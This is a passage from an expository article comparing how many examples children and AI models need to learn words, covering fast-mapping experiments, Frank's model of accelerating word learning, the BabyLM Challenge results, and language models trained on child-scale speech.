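| Expressed in behaviour | 10 | 72 megabytes | 0.0000024 |

In the first row of the table, the child has received thousands of times as much data as the language model, but in the sixth row the child has received hundreds of times less. It is reasonable to count the data at the optic nerve, as LeCun does, because all visual information passes through it to reach the brain. It is also reasonable to count at the visual cortex, because much of the work of recognising objects begins there.

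Unlike the other rows, the last row measures how fast a person acts. Its figure of ten bits a second is for a practised adult, and a toddler who has just learned to talk probably manages less. The figure doesn't limit how much the child has learned, because a person can know a great deal and express only a little of it at a time.

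## How many examples does it take to learn one word?

People who contrast children with machines often say that a child can learn a word from one example. The claim goes back to experiments on fast mapping, the quick first link a child makes between a new word and what it refers to. In the best-known experiment, preschoolers heard a new word for olive green, and most learned much less than the claim suggests.

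### Learning "chromium"

In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) tested 19 three-year-olds. During ordinary nursery-school activities, a teacher took each child aside, pointed out two trays, one red and one olive, and asked for "the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The child could find the right tray by avoiding the red one, and had no reason to think this was a lesson.

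Seven to ten days later, a researcher showed the children nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of the 19 (42%) chose olive, but so did 6 of 20 children (30%) who had never heard the word, perhaps because olive looked odd beside the more ordinary colours. With so few children, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Some children showed traces of learning on other tests. One called olive "crum". Of the eight children who understood a question about which words name colours, four accepted "chromium" but rejected the made-up word "tearval". Carey and Bartlett concluded that about half the children had learned something from one encounter. They arranged two more encounters ten weeks later, after which only one child could name olive, pick it out and confirm that "chromium" was a colour. Eight still showed no sign of having learned anything.

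Carey and Bartlett also describe a 1978 dissertation by Rice on 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words. They needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red" for red objects, and then 52 to learn "green". Seven needed an average of 430 trials to tell the two apart, and the other four still couldn't after 1,000. Among the children who heard "chromium", those who knew nine or more colour words did no better than those who knew four or fewer. Knowing one or two colour words seems to make the next one far easier to learn, and knowing many more seems to add little.

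### Choosing the right object and remembering its name

In 1997, Markson and Bloom reported much better memory for the names of objects. Three- and four-year-olds and adults played a game with four familiar objects and six new ones, and heard the researcher call one of the new ones a "koba". A month later, both groups could still pick out the koba. They also remembered which object the researcher had described as a gift from an uncle, so the ability isn't limited to words.

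In *Fast mapping across time*, Vlach and Sandhofer (2012) suspected that experiments like this one gave children too much help. Researchers had often drawn attention to the object, repeated its name up to nine times or reminded the children of it just before the test. Vlach and Sandhofer used the same kind of game but said the name only once, in passing ("Let's measure the 'koba'"), and gave no reminder. They tested 54 three-year-olds and 54 university students, a third of each group immediately, a third after a week and a third after a month. Most of the children and nearly all the students chose correctly when tested immediately. In both groups, those tested after a week or a month did much worse, and most of the forgetting happened early, as it does with other kinds of memory.

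A larger experiment found that some of these memories last. Holland, Simpson and Riggs (2015), in *Young children retain fast mapped object labels better than shape*, taught 354 London children aged three and four one new word each. They asked, for example, for "the blue koba", which the child could find by its colour. Of the children who chose correctly, 71% could still pick out the koba from the new objects after five minutes, and 58% of a separate group could after a week.

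Those percentages include lucky guesses, because a child who had forgotten the name still had a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly among the three new objects. If every child either remembered or guessed, then:

share who remembered = (share correct − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3)

By this formula, about 57% remembered after five minutes and 37% after a week. New words for colours (like "chromium"), shapes and textures were harder to remember than names for objects (like "koba"). Between 49% and 76% of the children chose correctly for these words after five minutes, but only 36% or 37% did after a week, about the rate expected from guessing. One example can therefore be enough for a minority of preschoolers to form a lasting memory of an object's name.

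Two-year-olds forget faster. In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants* (2008), Horst and Samuelson showed each child new objects alongside familiar ones and asked for a new one by an unfamiliar name. A child who knows the word "block" can work out that "roke" must be the other object. *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds* (Spiegel and Halberda, 2011) reports that the children heard eight new names in a session and chose the right object 69% of the time. Five minutes later, they did no better than chance at matching the names to the objects. But they remembered the first four names if the researcher also named the objects for them directly.

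The number of names was only part of the problem. In a version with just one new name, 12 of 20 children chose the right object, but only 3 of those 12 picked it out again five minutes later, compared with about four expected from guessing.

Kucker and Samuelson (2010), in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*, tested whether children remember a word-object pairing better if the word or the object is already familiar. Some two-year-olds first played with the new objects without hearing their names, while others first pushed on-screen buttons that played the new words. The table includes the one-name version of the earlier experiment for comparison.

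| Preparation | Chose the right object | Remembered after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None (Horst and Samuelson) | 12 of 20 | 3 of 12 |
| None (Kucker and Samuelson) | 18 of 20 | 8 of 18 |
| Heard the new words | 18 of 20 | 6 of 18 |
| Handled the objects; the named one was a favourite | 13 of 19 | 10 of 13 |
| Handled the objects; the named one was not a favourite | 14 of 20 | 10 of 14 |

Handling the objects helped in both experiments that included it, though the groups were small. The children who handled objects got no more named examples than the others, only a minute or two with objects that nobody had named. Counting named examples leaves out that part of the learning, just as counting labelled photographs leaves out a network's pretraining.

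### How often does a child hear a word before saying it?

Outside the laboratory, children usually hear their early words far more than once before they use them. Frank estimates the number in the 2026 study of accelerating returns by multiplying three quantities:

exposures = running words heard per month × age in months × the word's share of running words

If a child hears 561,000 words a month, a word that makes up one in every 5,000 of them comes up about 112 times a month, or about 1,800 times by 16 months. The median American child says only 40 words at that age, so a child can hear many words hundreds or thousands of times without saying them.

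These totals overstate how many exposures a child needs to learn what a word means. The median 16-month-old understands 169 words on the checklist, about four times as many as they say. A child who first says "book" after 1,800 exposures may have understood it after a few hundred.

Deb Roy, a researcher at MIT, made the fullest record of one child learning to speak by recording his own son. According to *Wag the Dog*, the family installed cameras throughout the house and recorded for 8 to 10 hours a day over three years, producing 90,000 hours of video. Roy compressed six months of the recordings into 40 seconds in which the boy's "gaga" gradually becomes "water".

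In *Predicting the Birth of a Spoken Word* (2015), Roy and colleagues used these recordings to test what makes a child say one word earlier than another. The boy tended to say a word earlier if he had heard it in distinctive places, at distinctive times of day or in distinctive conversations. This distinctiveness predicted when he first said a word better than the number of times he had heard it. That is evidence against any fixed number of exposures per word, although it comes from a single child.

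Repetition also seems to help more in some forms than in others. *Word Repetition and Isolation are Intertwined in Children's Early Language Experiences* (Nencheva, Schwab and colleagues, 2024) examined a large database of North American speech to children. Parents often repeat a word in nearby sentences and say it by itself, as in "Look at the dog. Dog!" Children tend to learn a word earlier if these two habits go together for that word.

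In *How Data Drive Early Word Learning* (2017), Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that a child needs far fewer examples, about ten "effective learning instances" per word. They inferred this number from the ages at which children in several languages learn each word, without observing the instances themselves. Their model assumes that a child learns a word once enough useful occasions have occurred.

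The spread of those ages contains information about the number of occasions. Suppose useful occasions arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and a child needs *k* of them. Then:

standard deviation of the waiting time ÷ average waiting time = 1/√*k*

If one occasion were enough to learn a word, the standard deviation of the wait would be as large as the average wait. If it took ten, good and bad luck would partly cancel out, and the standard deviation would fall to about 32% of the average. For a word with an average wait of 20 months, about two-thirds of children would then learn it within roughly six months of that average.

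An effective instance is therefore very different from an exposure. If a child hears a word 1,800 times before saying it, and ten of those times are effective, only one exposure in 180 counts. Ten effective instances are not comparable to ten labelled photographs, because nobody counted the exposures that went into each instance.

### Does each exposure count for more as a child gets older?

In a 2026 study, Frank asks whether exposures to a word become more useful as children get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler who hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo may repeat it the next day. In the study's model, a child learns a word when exposures to it add up to a threshold, which is higher for some words than others.

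The first equation in the model gives the probability that a child says a particular word:

*P* = *e*<sup>θ − δ</sup> ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>θ − δ</sup>)

Here δ is the difficulty of the word, which corresponds to the size of its bucket, and θ is the child's ability, which reflects how much evidence has accumulated. If the two are equal, the child has a 50% chance of saying the word. The second equation describes how ability grows with age *t*, in months:

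θ(*t*) = ξ + κ log(*t*/18) + log(*H*)

The term ξ is the child's efficiency at 18 months, and *H* is the number of waking hours in a month, which Frank sets at 365. The important term is κ. Every drop is the same size if κ is 1, and later drops are bigger if κ is greater than 1.

For example, if a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months is only 13% with a κ of 1, but 75% with a κ of 11.5. At the higher κ, one exposure at 24 months counts in the model as much as about 20 exposures at 18 months.

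Frank fitted the model to checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Three of the five datasets came from American children, one from Norwegian and one from Japanese children. Parents had filled in the checklist at least three times for each child, because it's impossible to tell from a single checklist whether a child learns efficiently throughout or is speeding up. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and they hardly changed when Frank removed the easiest and hardest words from the lists.

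The model also made better predictions when it included acceleration. Frank compared versions with and without acceleration, using five earlier checklists from each of 371 Norwegian children to predict the next one. The version with acceleration did better for 92% of the children. Its estimates of how fast an individual child's learning was speeding up were much less reliable, because most families had filled in too few checklists.

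Children's learning curves could be steep, and κ high, even if later exposures are worth no more than earlier ones. If exposures arrive at random and a child needs 50 of equal value to learn a word, the chance that the child has learned it rises with age about as steeply as it does with a κ of 11.

But differences between children make it unlikely that the number of words a child has heard fully explains how many the child says. By Frank's estimate, about one child in six hears at least 1.71 times as many words as average. If only the total mattered, a 16-month-old in that group would say at least as many words as an average 27-month-old. The average 24-month-old already says 312 words, yet about 90% of 16-month-olds say fewer than 154. Older children seem to have some advantage besides having heard more words, but this comparison doesn't show whether it is a more mature brain, clearer speech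 or better ways of learning.

Frank's estimate of exposures per word can also be interpreted in more than one way. Children had heard later-learned nouns far fewer times than earlier-learned ones by the age at which half of the children said the word. That age accounted for 38% of the variation in exposures among nouns, but only 7% among action words and 3% among descriptive words. The choice of words for the checklist may exaggerate the pattern, because a rare word is likely to be on a list for toddlers only if toddlers find it easy to learn.

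### Language models with the same kind of input

Frank compared the children with copies of GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, trained from scratch on up to 24 million words of conversation with children. Frank tracked the models' surprisal, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. As a model learns how people use "dog", its surprisal at "dog" falls where the word fits. Frank measured how steeply surprisal fell for about 600 checklist words and found values of κ clustered around 1.

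Those models went through the same text 20 times, which no child does. Frank therefore trained another 180 models on amounts of text ranging from half a million to 24 million words, so that additional training came from new text instead of repetition. These models showed no acceleration either.

They followed a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as its training data grow:

*L* = *E* + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

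*L* is the average surprisal, *D* is the number of words of training text and *E* is the part of the surprisal that no amount of data can remove. *B* and β are constants, and β was about 0.32. Each doubling of the text therefore removed about 20% of the surprisal above *E*, whether the model started with one million words or ten million. Doubling from ten million takes ten times as much new text as doubling from one million, so each additional word contributes less as the dataset grows.

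The contrast with children is large, but the two measurements aren't fully equivalent. A checklist records only whether a child says a word, whereas surprisal falls gradually. Frank still found a large difference after applying the same curve-fitting method to both, but using the same method doesn't make the measurements equivalent. The children's results also depend on parents' reports of speech, so part of the apparent acceleration could come from children getting better at pronouncing words they already know. Frank acknowledges that the evidence comes from comparing how well models fit, not from experiments that changed children's input.

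### Attention to shape

Experiments have confirmed one way a child can learn more from each example, which is to apply a new name to other things of the same shape. *Developmental changes in visual object recognition between 18 and 24 months* (Pereira and Smith, 2009) describes a common test in which a researcher shows a child an unfamiliar object, says "This is a dax!" and asks which other things have the same name. Two- and three-year-olds usually choose things of the same shape, even if the colour or material differs. Children under 18 months do so less consistently.

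This preference for shape is a prior that can reduce the number of examples a child needs. Someone who sees one red plastic cup on a table and hears "cup" could conclude that the word means red things, plastic things or things on tables. A child who expects objects with the same name to have similar shapes can set most of these possibilities aside at once. That expectation would be wrong for "red", which may be one reason colour words take so much longer to learn.

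Children seem to acquire this habit partly by learning words, and it emerges when they can say between 50 and 150 object names. In a 2002 experiment that Pereira and Smith cite, teaching young children to pay attention to shape made their vocabularies grow faster outside the laboratory too. Because the researchers changed what the children attended to, the experiment is stronger evidence than a growth curve that the habit speeds up word learning.

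The way children see shape also changes at this age. Pereira and Smith tested 64 children aged 16 to 29 months with three versions of familiar things such as cows and airplanes: a realistic toy, the same toy covered in clay and painted black, and a rough model built from a few foam blocks. Children at different stages differed reliably only on the foam models, and those who could say more object names recognised more of these models. This result alone doesn't show whether learning names improves a child's grasp of shape or the other way round.

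Researchers disagree about how specialised such abilities are. Earlier theories proposed that children have built-in constraints on what words can mean. Samuelson and McMurray, in *What does it take to learn a word*, argue that more recent evidence favours general processes of memory and attention working on rich input. Their view fits the findings that children forget "koba" and that they remember an uncle's gift as well as they remember the word, but neither result rules out a small advantage specific to words.

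### An exposure is not a labelled example

People checked the label on each photograph in ImageNet, but a child may hear "cow" with no cow in sight, as in "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows." That sentence is an exposure to the word, and the child could learn something about the word from it, but not what a cow looks like.

*Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often speech matches the scene in front of a child, using 325 hours of speech from head-camera videos of 19 American children aged 5 to 36 months. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, scored how well each utterance matched the video frames recorded as it was spoken. Remarks such as "There's your green chair" received high scores.

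On average, only 12.64% of the utterances matched the scene closely. The figure was around 8% in some families and 16% in others. Adults' speech matched more often than the children's own, and sentences with concrete words tended to match better than those with abstract words.

To check CLIP's scores, Tan and colleagues had 80 adults match utterances to frames, with four options each time. The adults did better on pairs that CLIP had scored highly, but they were right only about half the time on pairs that scored close to the cut-off for a good match. CLIP also gave "Should I get you a fork?" a high score for a kitchen scene with no fork in view, and it left out the edges of each frame, where the page of a book might be.

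The method could miss useful moments too, because it used only frames recorded during the utterance. A parent who says "ball" two seconds before the ball rolls into view still gives the child a chance to learn the word. The true share of useful exposures could be well above or below 12.64%, depending on how much delay between word and object a child can handle.

At this percentage, about 230 of the 1,800 exposures in the earlier example would be close matches by 16 months. A word for a common object would probably have more, since people tend to use such words when the object is present. Many of the matches would involve the same few objects in the same few rooms. Even so, 230 is a better number than 1,800 to compare with a count of labelled photographs, though both are far more than one.

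### Counting a machine's examples

A network trained from scratch on the ImageNet challenge set gets 732 to 1,300 labelled photographs per category, about three to six times the estimated 230 close matches for a toddler's word. But VGG-19, one of the networks Huber and colleagues compared with children, processed 95 million pictures during training, counting repeats. That averages 95,000 per category, more than 400 times the toddler's estimated total.

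Neither ratio measures sample efficiency, because the network and the toddler learn different tasks. The network must distinguish 120 breeds of dog, while the toddler has to say "dog" as well as recognise the animal. What the network learns about edges, fur and legs from one animal also helps it recognise others, so it would need more photographs per category if it had only a few categories.

A pretrained network can learn a new category from far fewer examples, which is called few-shot learning. SAM 3's score on specialised pictures more than doubled after training on ten examples of each kind of object, but it was still low.

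*An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans* directly compared few-shot learning in adults and networks. Lee and DiCarlo designed 128 strange three-dimensional objects and grouped them into 64 pairs. On each trial, a person saw one object for a fifth of a second, from a random angle and against a random background, then pressed one of two keys and found out whether the choice was right. About 50 people learned each pair over 100 trials.

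Adults came close to their best accuracy after about six pictures. They could recognise an object fairly well in new positions and sizes after seeing one view of it. Lee and DiCarlo then gave the same task to 1,932 models. Each used a fixed description of the picture, mostly taken from the middle layers of an existing image network, and a simple rule trained to separate the two objects. Some models predicted people's results surprisingly well, but all differed reliably from people, especially after only a few examples.

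The experiment dates from the end of 2022, and current networks are much stronger. The models also could change only how they used the description of a picture, not the description itself, so their results don't set a limit on what a network can do. The figure of six examples is limited too, because it comes from adults, who had decades of visual experience before the first trial.

Language models can also learn a word from a few examples. A current chatbot can usually use a made-up word correctly after one definition or a couple of sample sentences. This is called in-context learning, because the model uses the text in its prompt and its parameters don't change. Frank points out that this ability typically appears only after a model has trained on far more data than a child receives.

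In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025), Wang, Jiang and colleagues tried to teach models to learn words from a few examples, using less training text. They gave a model a few sentences in which a placeholder stood for a new word, trained it to write another sentence using that word, and repeated this with many different words so that the model would learn how to learn a word. After training this way on roughly the amount of speech a child hears, all of it addressed to children, small models learned new words from a few examples about as well as a large language model pretrained on orders of magnitude more text.

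This is a promising answer to Frank's finding because it suggests that the training method, as well as the amount of data, limits how quickly a language model can learn new words. But the small models practised using new words in sentences, which is a narrower skill than linking "koba" to an object on a table. Children also don't do comparable exercises with placeholders, although learning one word after another may serve a similar purpose.

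### Counterparts for a two-year-old and a six-year-old

A two-year-old can typically say a few hundred words and, at Frank's average rate, has heard about 13 million, counting repeats. The fairest machine counterpart is a model partway through child-scale training, with a similar amount of language and some visual experience. A comparison of how the two learned their first few hundred words should count every exposure, starting from birth for the child and from random parameters for the model. A leading language model that learns a word from one prompt is a poor match, because it has already trained on hundreds of thousands of times as much language as the child has heard.

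A six-year-old is closer to a pretrained model. At the same rate, the child has heard about 40 million running words, and by Anglin's estimate knows around 10,000 words. Comparing how many examples the child and the model each need to learn one more word is reasonable if the comparison also reports how much input each had already learned from. A network that starts with random parameters would be the wrong counterpart because it has to learn what an object looks like before it can learn what a koba is.

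Both comparisons should include a delay. Two-year-olds who could find the roke had usually forgotten its name five minutes later, and a chatbot loses a new word once the text that explained it is no longer in its input, unless other software saves that text. Keeping the word without such help requires further training to change the model's parameters. A fair count for either learner would therefore be the number of examples it needs to still know the word a week later, after learning other things in between.

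## What does a language model learn from a child's amount of language?

A five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million running words, while the leading language models train on trillions. Any ability these models have might therefore depend on the extra text. Researchers rule this out with child-scale training, which means training a model from random parameters on no more text than a child receives. Any ability the model acquires this way can be learned from that much text. If the model lacks an ability that children have, the amount of text can't be the reason, because the child didn't have more.

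Frank trained the GPT-2 models used in the word-learning comparison this way. But most of the evidence comes from the BabyLM Challenge, which has run every year since 2023.

### The rules and the text

Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge train a language model on at most 100 million words, counting repeats, or 10 million in a smaller track. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, based these limits on an estimate that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year. That comes to between 24 million and 84 million by age 12, which they rounded up to 100 million. The 10 million limit corresponds to what a child hears in the first two to five years.

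The smaller limit is the better match for a preschooler. Most five-year-olds already speak in grammatical sentences, and 100 million words is well above Frank's upper bound for that age.

The organisers supply suitable text, but it differs from what any real child hears. In 2023, conversations with children made up only 5% of it, because the available transcripts contained fewer than 10 million words. Film subtitles made up 31%, and the rest included children's stories, older books, educational videos and Wikipedia. About 40% of the text was meant for children or suitable for them. By 2025 the organisers had raised the share of conversations with children to 29%, and entrants could also assemble their own text. Choshen and colleagues report that the organisers cleaned the collection for 2026, after an analysis showed that it contained more hateful and toxic sentences than the training text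 of larger models such as BERT.

### What the tests measure

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For a model that predicts the next word, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words:

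*P*(sentence) = *P*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*w*<sub>2</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*w*<sub>3</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>) × …

Some models predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The organisers test these models by hiding one word at a time and combining the results. Guessing would be right half the time. The test suits small models because it doesn't require them to follow instructions or write anything.

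A supplement to BLiMP uses the same method for questions and dialogue. For example, if one speaker asks a question starting with "Can I", the reply should normally start with "You", not "I".

GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE test meaning. One of their tasks is to decide whether "Some boys play sports" follows from "Three tall boys are playing soccer". The organisers' own small models did no better than chance on these tasks without further training. Entrants therefore train their models on labelled examples of each task before testing them, so a high score partly reflects those examples.

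The 2023 round also tested whether models classify sentences by grammatical or superficial features when either would work. In one version, every sentence in the positive group contains both an adjective and the word "the", while sentences in the other group contain neither. The organisers then present "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked" to find out which feature the model used. A score of 1 means that it always used the grammatical feature, the adjective, and −1 that it always used the superficial one, the word "the".

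### Near-human grammar in 2023

A model called ELC-BERT won both text-only tracks in 2023. The table compares it with OPT-125M, the best of the standard models the organisers trained as baselines, and with Llama 2, a large model Meta released that year. The row for 20 passes comes from a later experiment.

| Model | Training text | Grammar (BLiMP) | Questions and dialogue | Meaning (GLUE) | Preference for grammatical rules |
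|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 10 million words | 63% | 53% | 62% | 0.10 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 67% | 74% | 0.29 |
| OPT-125M | 100 million words | 75% | 68% | 70% | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 77% | 78% | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT, 20 passes | 100 million words | 83% | 67% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 75% | 84% | 0.26 |

On BLiMP, ELC-BERT did as well as a model trained on about 15,000 times as much text. Another entry scored 86%, about three points below people. The preference for grammatical rules was unexpected, because earlier work had suggested that similar models needed more than a billion words to develop one.

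These results involved a lot of repetition. The 2023 rules limited the amount of text but not how many times a model could go through it. ELC-BERT made more than 450 passes over the 100 million words, or about 45 billion words in total, counting repeats, and more than 2,000 passes over the smaller set. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, retrained it with 20 passes. Its grammar score fell by only two points, but its score for questions and dialogue fell by ten points, and it no longer clearly beat the other leading entries. They couldn't reproduce the original training exactly, so fewer passes may not explain the whole drop.

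Since 2025 the rules have limited the total number of words a model can see in training, including repeats, to 1 billion in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one. This usually allows ten passes through the training data. The organisers considered hundreds of repeats implausible for a child, but even 1 billion words is about 17 times Frank's upper bound for a five-year-old.

Wilcox and colleagues suggest that the rules of questions and dialogue are hard to learn from little data, because models scored lower on the supplement than on BLiMP. But the table shows that Llama 2 scored only 75% on the supplement, so a shortage of text can't be the main reason ELC-BERT scored 77%.

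The gap between small and large models is much wider when they have to produce language. Wilcox and colleagues report that BabyLM models often write repetitive and sometimes nonsensical text, and that they are poor at following instructions or learning from examples in a prompt. Tests that only compare the probabilities of two sentences don't measure these abilities. ELC-BERT may be about as good as Llama 2 at English grammar, but it is clearly less capable overall.

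### Easy text first

Many adults use simpler sentences with young children, so many entrants sorted the training text from easy to hard. This approach, called curriculum learning, was the most popular in 2023 but brought only marginal gains. One team tried different vocabulary sizes, measures of difficulty and training tasks, and found no version that helped across the tests.

The idea of starting with simple language goes back to a 1993 experiment by Jeffrey Elman, in which a small network learned sentences with clauses inside other clauses only if it started with simple sentences or a limited memory. Six years later, Rohde and Plaut used more realistic sentences and found that holding back the complex ones could hinder learning. Wilcox and colleagues think the BabyLM results support Rohde and Plaut and add to doubts that children need simplified speech.

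The conclusion about networks is stronger than the one about children. When parents simplify a sentence, they are usually responding to something the child has just said or failed to understand, and sorting a fixed collection of text by difficulty doesn't reproduce that adjustment.

### A teacher, pictures and more languages

The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained simultaneously to predict the next word and to predict hidden words. For 2025, the organisers retrained it under the limit on passes through the training data and used it as a baseline. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports two scores for each model. One covers language tasks, including grammar, meaning and world knowledge. The other measures how closely a model matches human behaviour, such as how long people take to read each word, how they inflect made-up words and the ages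 at which children learn words. The tests had changed, so the scores aren't comparable with those from 2023.

| Track | Language tasks: winner | Language tasks: best baseline | Human-likeness: winner | Human-likeness: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Interaction with a teacher | 54.4 | 54.1 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
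| Text and pictures (one entry) | 49.0 | 55.8 | −9.3 | 7.6 |

No entry in the larger text track beat the previous year's winner. The best baseline scored less than six points higher with 100 million words than with 10 million, a modest gain for ten times as much text. Changing the model's design or training task again worked better than using a curriculum.

In the winning entry to the new interaction track, a small model wrote endings to stories, and a larger Llama model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. Training then adjusted the small model's parameters to raise its scores. The entry narrowly beat the track's baseline but did worse than GPT-BERT, which was trained only on text. Choshen and colleagues dropped the interaction and picture tracks for 2026, although entrants may still use either method in the text tracks.

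This failure is weak evidence about whether conversation helps children. Marks for a story are a very poor substitute for a parent's reply, and the two models had no shared surroundings to talk about. Entrants also had only one year to work on the method.

The 2026 multilingual track limits English, Dutch and Chinese training text to 100 million words in total. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes a model that was in first place at the time of submission, 11 points above the baseline. To improve the training text, Edman and Fraser used a large language model to summarise the English part and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. This is good engineering, but it complicates the comparison with a child. The small model's training text stayed within the limit, but its content was selected using a model trained on far more text.

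A French model trained on 100 million words also did well on grammar, getting 86% of the sentence pairs right on a test of Quebec French, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

### What 20 families' speech teaches a model

BabyLM holds the text roughly constant and varies the model. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, varied the text instead of the model, using transcripts from the BabyView head-camera recordings of children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained a separate model for each of 20 English-speaking American families on the speech recorded in that family, and trained others on mixtures of families. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens per family and totaled 2.84 million. They trained each model five times with different random starting values and averaged the results.

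Four tests covered different kinds of knowledge. Zorro is a grammar test like BLiMP with a smaller vocabulary. Another test checks whether words that people consider similar, such as "cup" and "mug", are also similar inside the model. COMPS tests whether a model can infer that a made-up kind of animal has the properties of the larger group it belongs to. EWoK tests everyday knowledge by having the model pick the plausible one of two continuations. The researchers removed test items containing words that never occurred in the transcripts. The table shows the results for the larger of their two GPT-2 models.

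| Test | Guessing | Average family (142,000 tokens) | Largest family (725,600 tokens) | All 20 families (2.84 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (Zorro) | 50% | 55.2% | 58.1% | 67.1% |
| Word similarity (correlation with people) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Inferring properties (COMPS) | 50% | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.1% |

Language models trained on a child's amount of language learned grammar well ahead of word meaning and knowledge of the world. They had started to learn which words are similar, but they answered questions about the world no better than random guessing.

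These amounts are far below what a child hears. At Frank's average rate, a child would hear 2.84 million running words in about five months, and as many words as the average family's transcript contains in little more than a week. The results therefore show the order in which a model learns things, but not that a child's full amount of speech is too little for learning world knowledge.

The BabyLM results include models trained on 100 million words, which is more than a five-year-old has heard. In 2025, scores on EWoK, a test of world knowledge, improved somewhat during training but stayed below 60%, while the best models got over 80% of the grammar pairs right. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study by Askari and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children on conversational norms, such as giving relevant answers and enough information.

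The content of the text seems to be part of the reason. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of TinyDialogues, a set of fictional conversations between children and adults that GPT-4 generated. Each of the four scores rose by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in this text. The researchers suggest that talk at home doesn't cover enough of the wider world. It also leaves out what everyone in the room can see, which a written dialogue has to describe.

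Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. Feng and colleagues checked whether any of 175 features of the transcripts could explain the differences. The best predictors included how strongly neighbouring words depended on each other and how varied the sequences of nouns, verbs and other word classes were. With 175 candidates and only 25 training sets, some of them overlapping, a few strong correlations would turn up by chance, so later studies need to test these predictors.

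Words that the models predicted better tended to be words that children say earlier. But a simple count of how often each word occurs predicted the age at which children learn it at least as well as any of the models did.

### One home or eighteen

In October 2026, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, returned to the BabyView recordings with more data and tighter controls. They trained models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children, about five days' worth at Frank's average rate, and tested each model on new speech from all 16 homes. They measured how well a model predicted the speech in bits per word:

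bits per word = −(1/*N*) × Σ log<sub>2</sub> *P*(word | earlier words)

*N* is the number of words in the test, and a lower result is better. On average, models needed 0.77 fewer bits per word for the home they were trained on than for other homes, so they gave the words that came next about 1.7 times as much probability. The advantage appeared for all 16 children, and 6 to 12 months later it was still about 0.46 bits.

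Most of this specialisation came from vocabulary. Words that did not appear in a model's training text accounted for about 95% of the advantage, although they made up only 6% of the words tested. Such words might include the name of a pet or an unusual toy. Feng and Frank also built a much simpler model that predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in the training text. Its estimates of how closely the homes resembled each other had a correlation of 0.91 with the networks' estimates. The networks had learned the homes' words and common phrases, and there was no sign that they learned better grammar from some homes than from others.

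The researchers then kept the training text at 100,000 words but drew it from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Going from one child to 18 improved prediction of speech from the whole group by about 0.36 bits, or 0.124 bits for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of children. Much of that gain probably arose because text from more children was more like the test text, which came from the whole group. A measure of how closely the training and test text matched explained 93% of the variation in scores, compared with 67% for the number of children. The researchers did not test the models on speech from a home outside the group.

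Grammar scores showed no clear trend with the number of children. Repeating the experiment with 250,000 words gave a slight improvement under one scoring method and no reliable improvement under the others. For learning grammar, 100,000 words from one household seem to be about as useful as 100,000 words from 18 households.

Feng and Frank also compared natural speech with the invented dialogues in TinyDialogues, using equal amounts of each, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. Models trained on natural speech generally did better on grammar, and those trained on invented dialogues often did better on word similarity. *Baby Scale* had found faster progress with invented text, but it used far more invented text than natural speech.

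Even the advantage in grammar varied from rule to rule, which an overall score can hide. Much of the advantage came from words such as "ever", which fits in "Only Tom ever laughs" but not in "Even Tom ever laughs". Models trained on real speech did about 32 points better on this kind of rule, though the researchers couldn't fully explain why. Models trained on invented dialogues did better on words such as "every" and "some".

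### What a success can prove

Training a language model on about as much language as a child hears bears most directly on an old argument in linguistics, associated with Noam Chomsky, that children hear too little to work out grammar from speech alone. For example, the statement "The dog is hungry" becomes the question "Is the dog hungry?" A child who had heard only such sentences might conclude that the first "is" moves to the front. That rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", yet children choose the right rule. According to the argument, they must have an inborn preference for it.

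If a model with no built-in grammar learns a grammatical rule from a child's amount of language, that amount is enough to learn the rule. Wilcox and colleagues therefore compared scores on the parts of BLiMP that linguists have discussed in this debate with scores on the rest. The 2023 entries did about equally well on both, which is evidence against the claim that such rules can't be learned from so little text.

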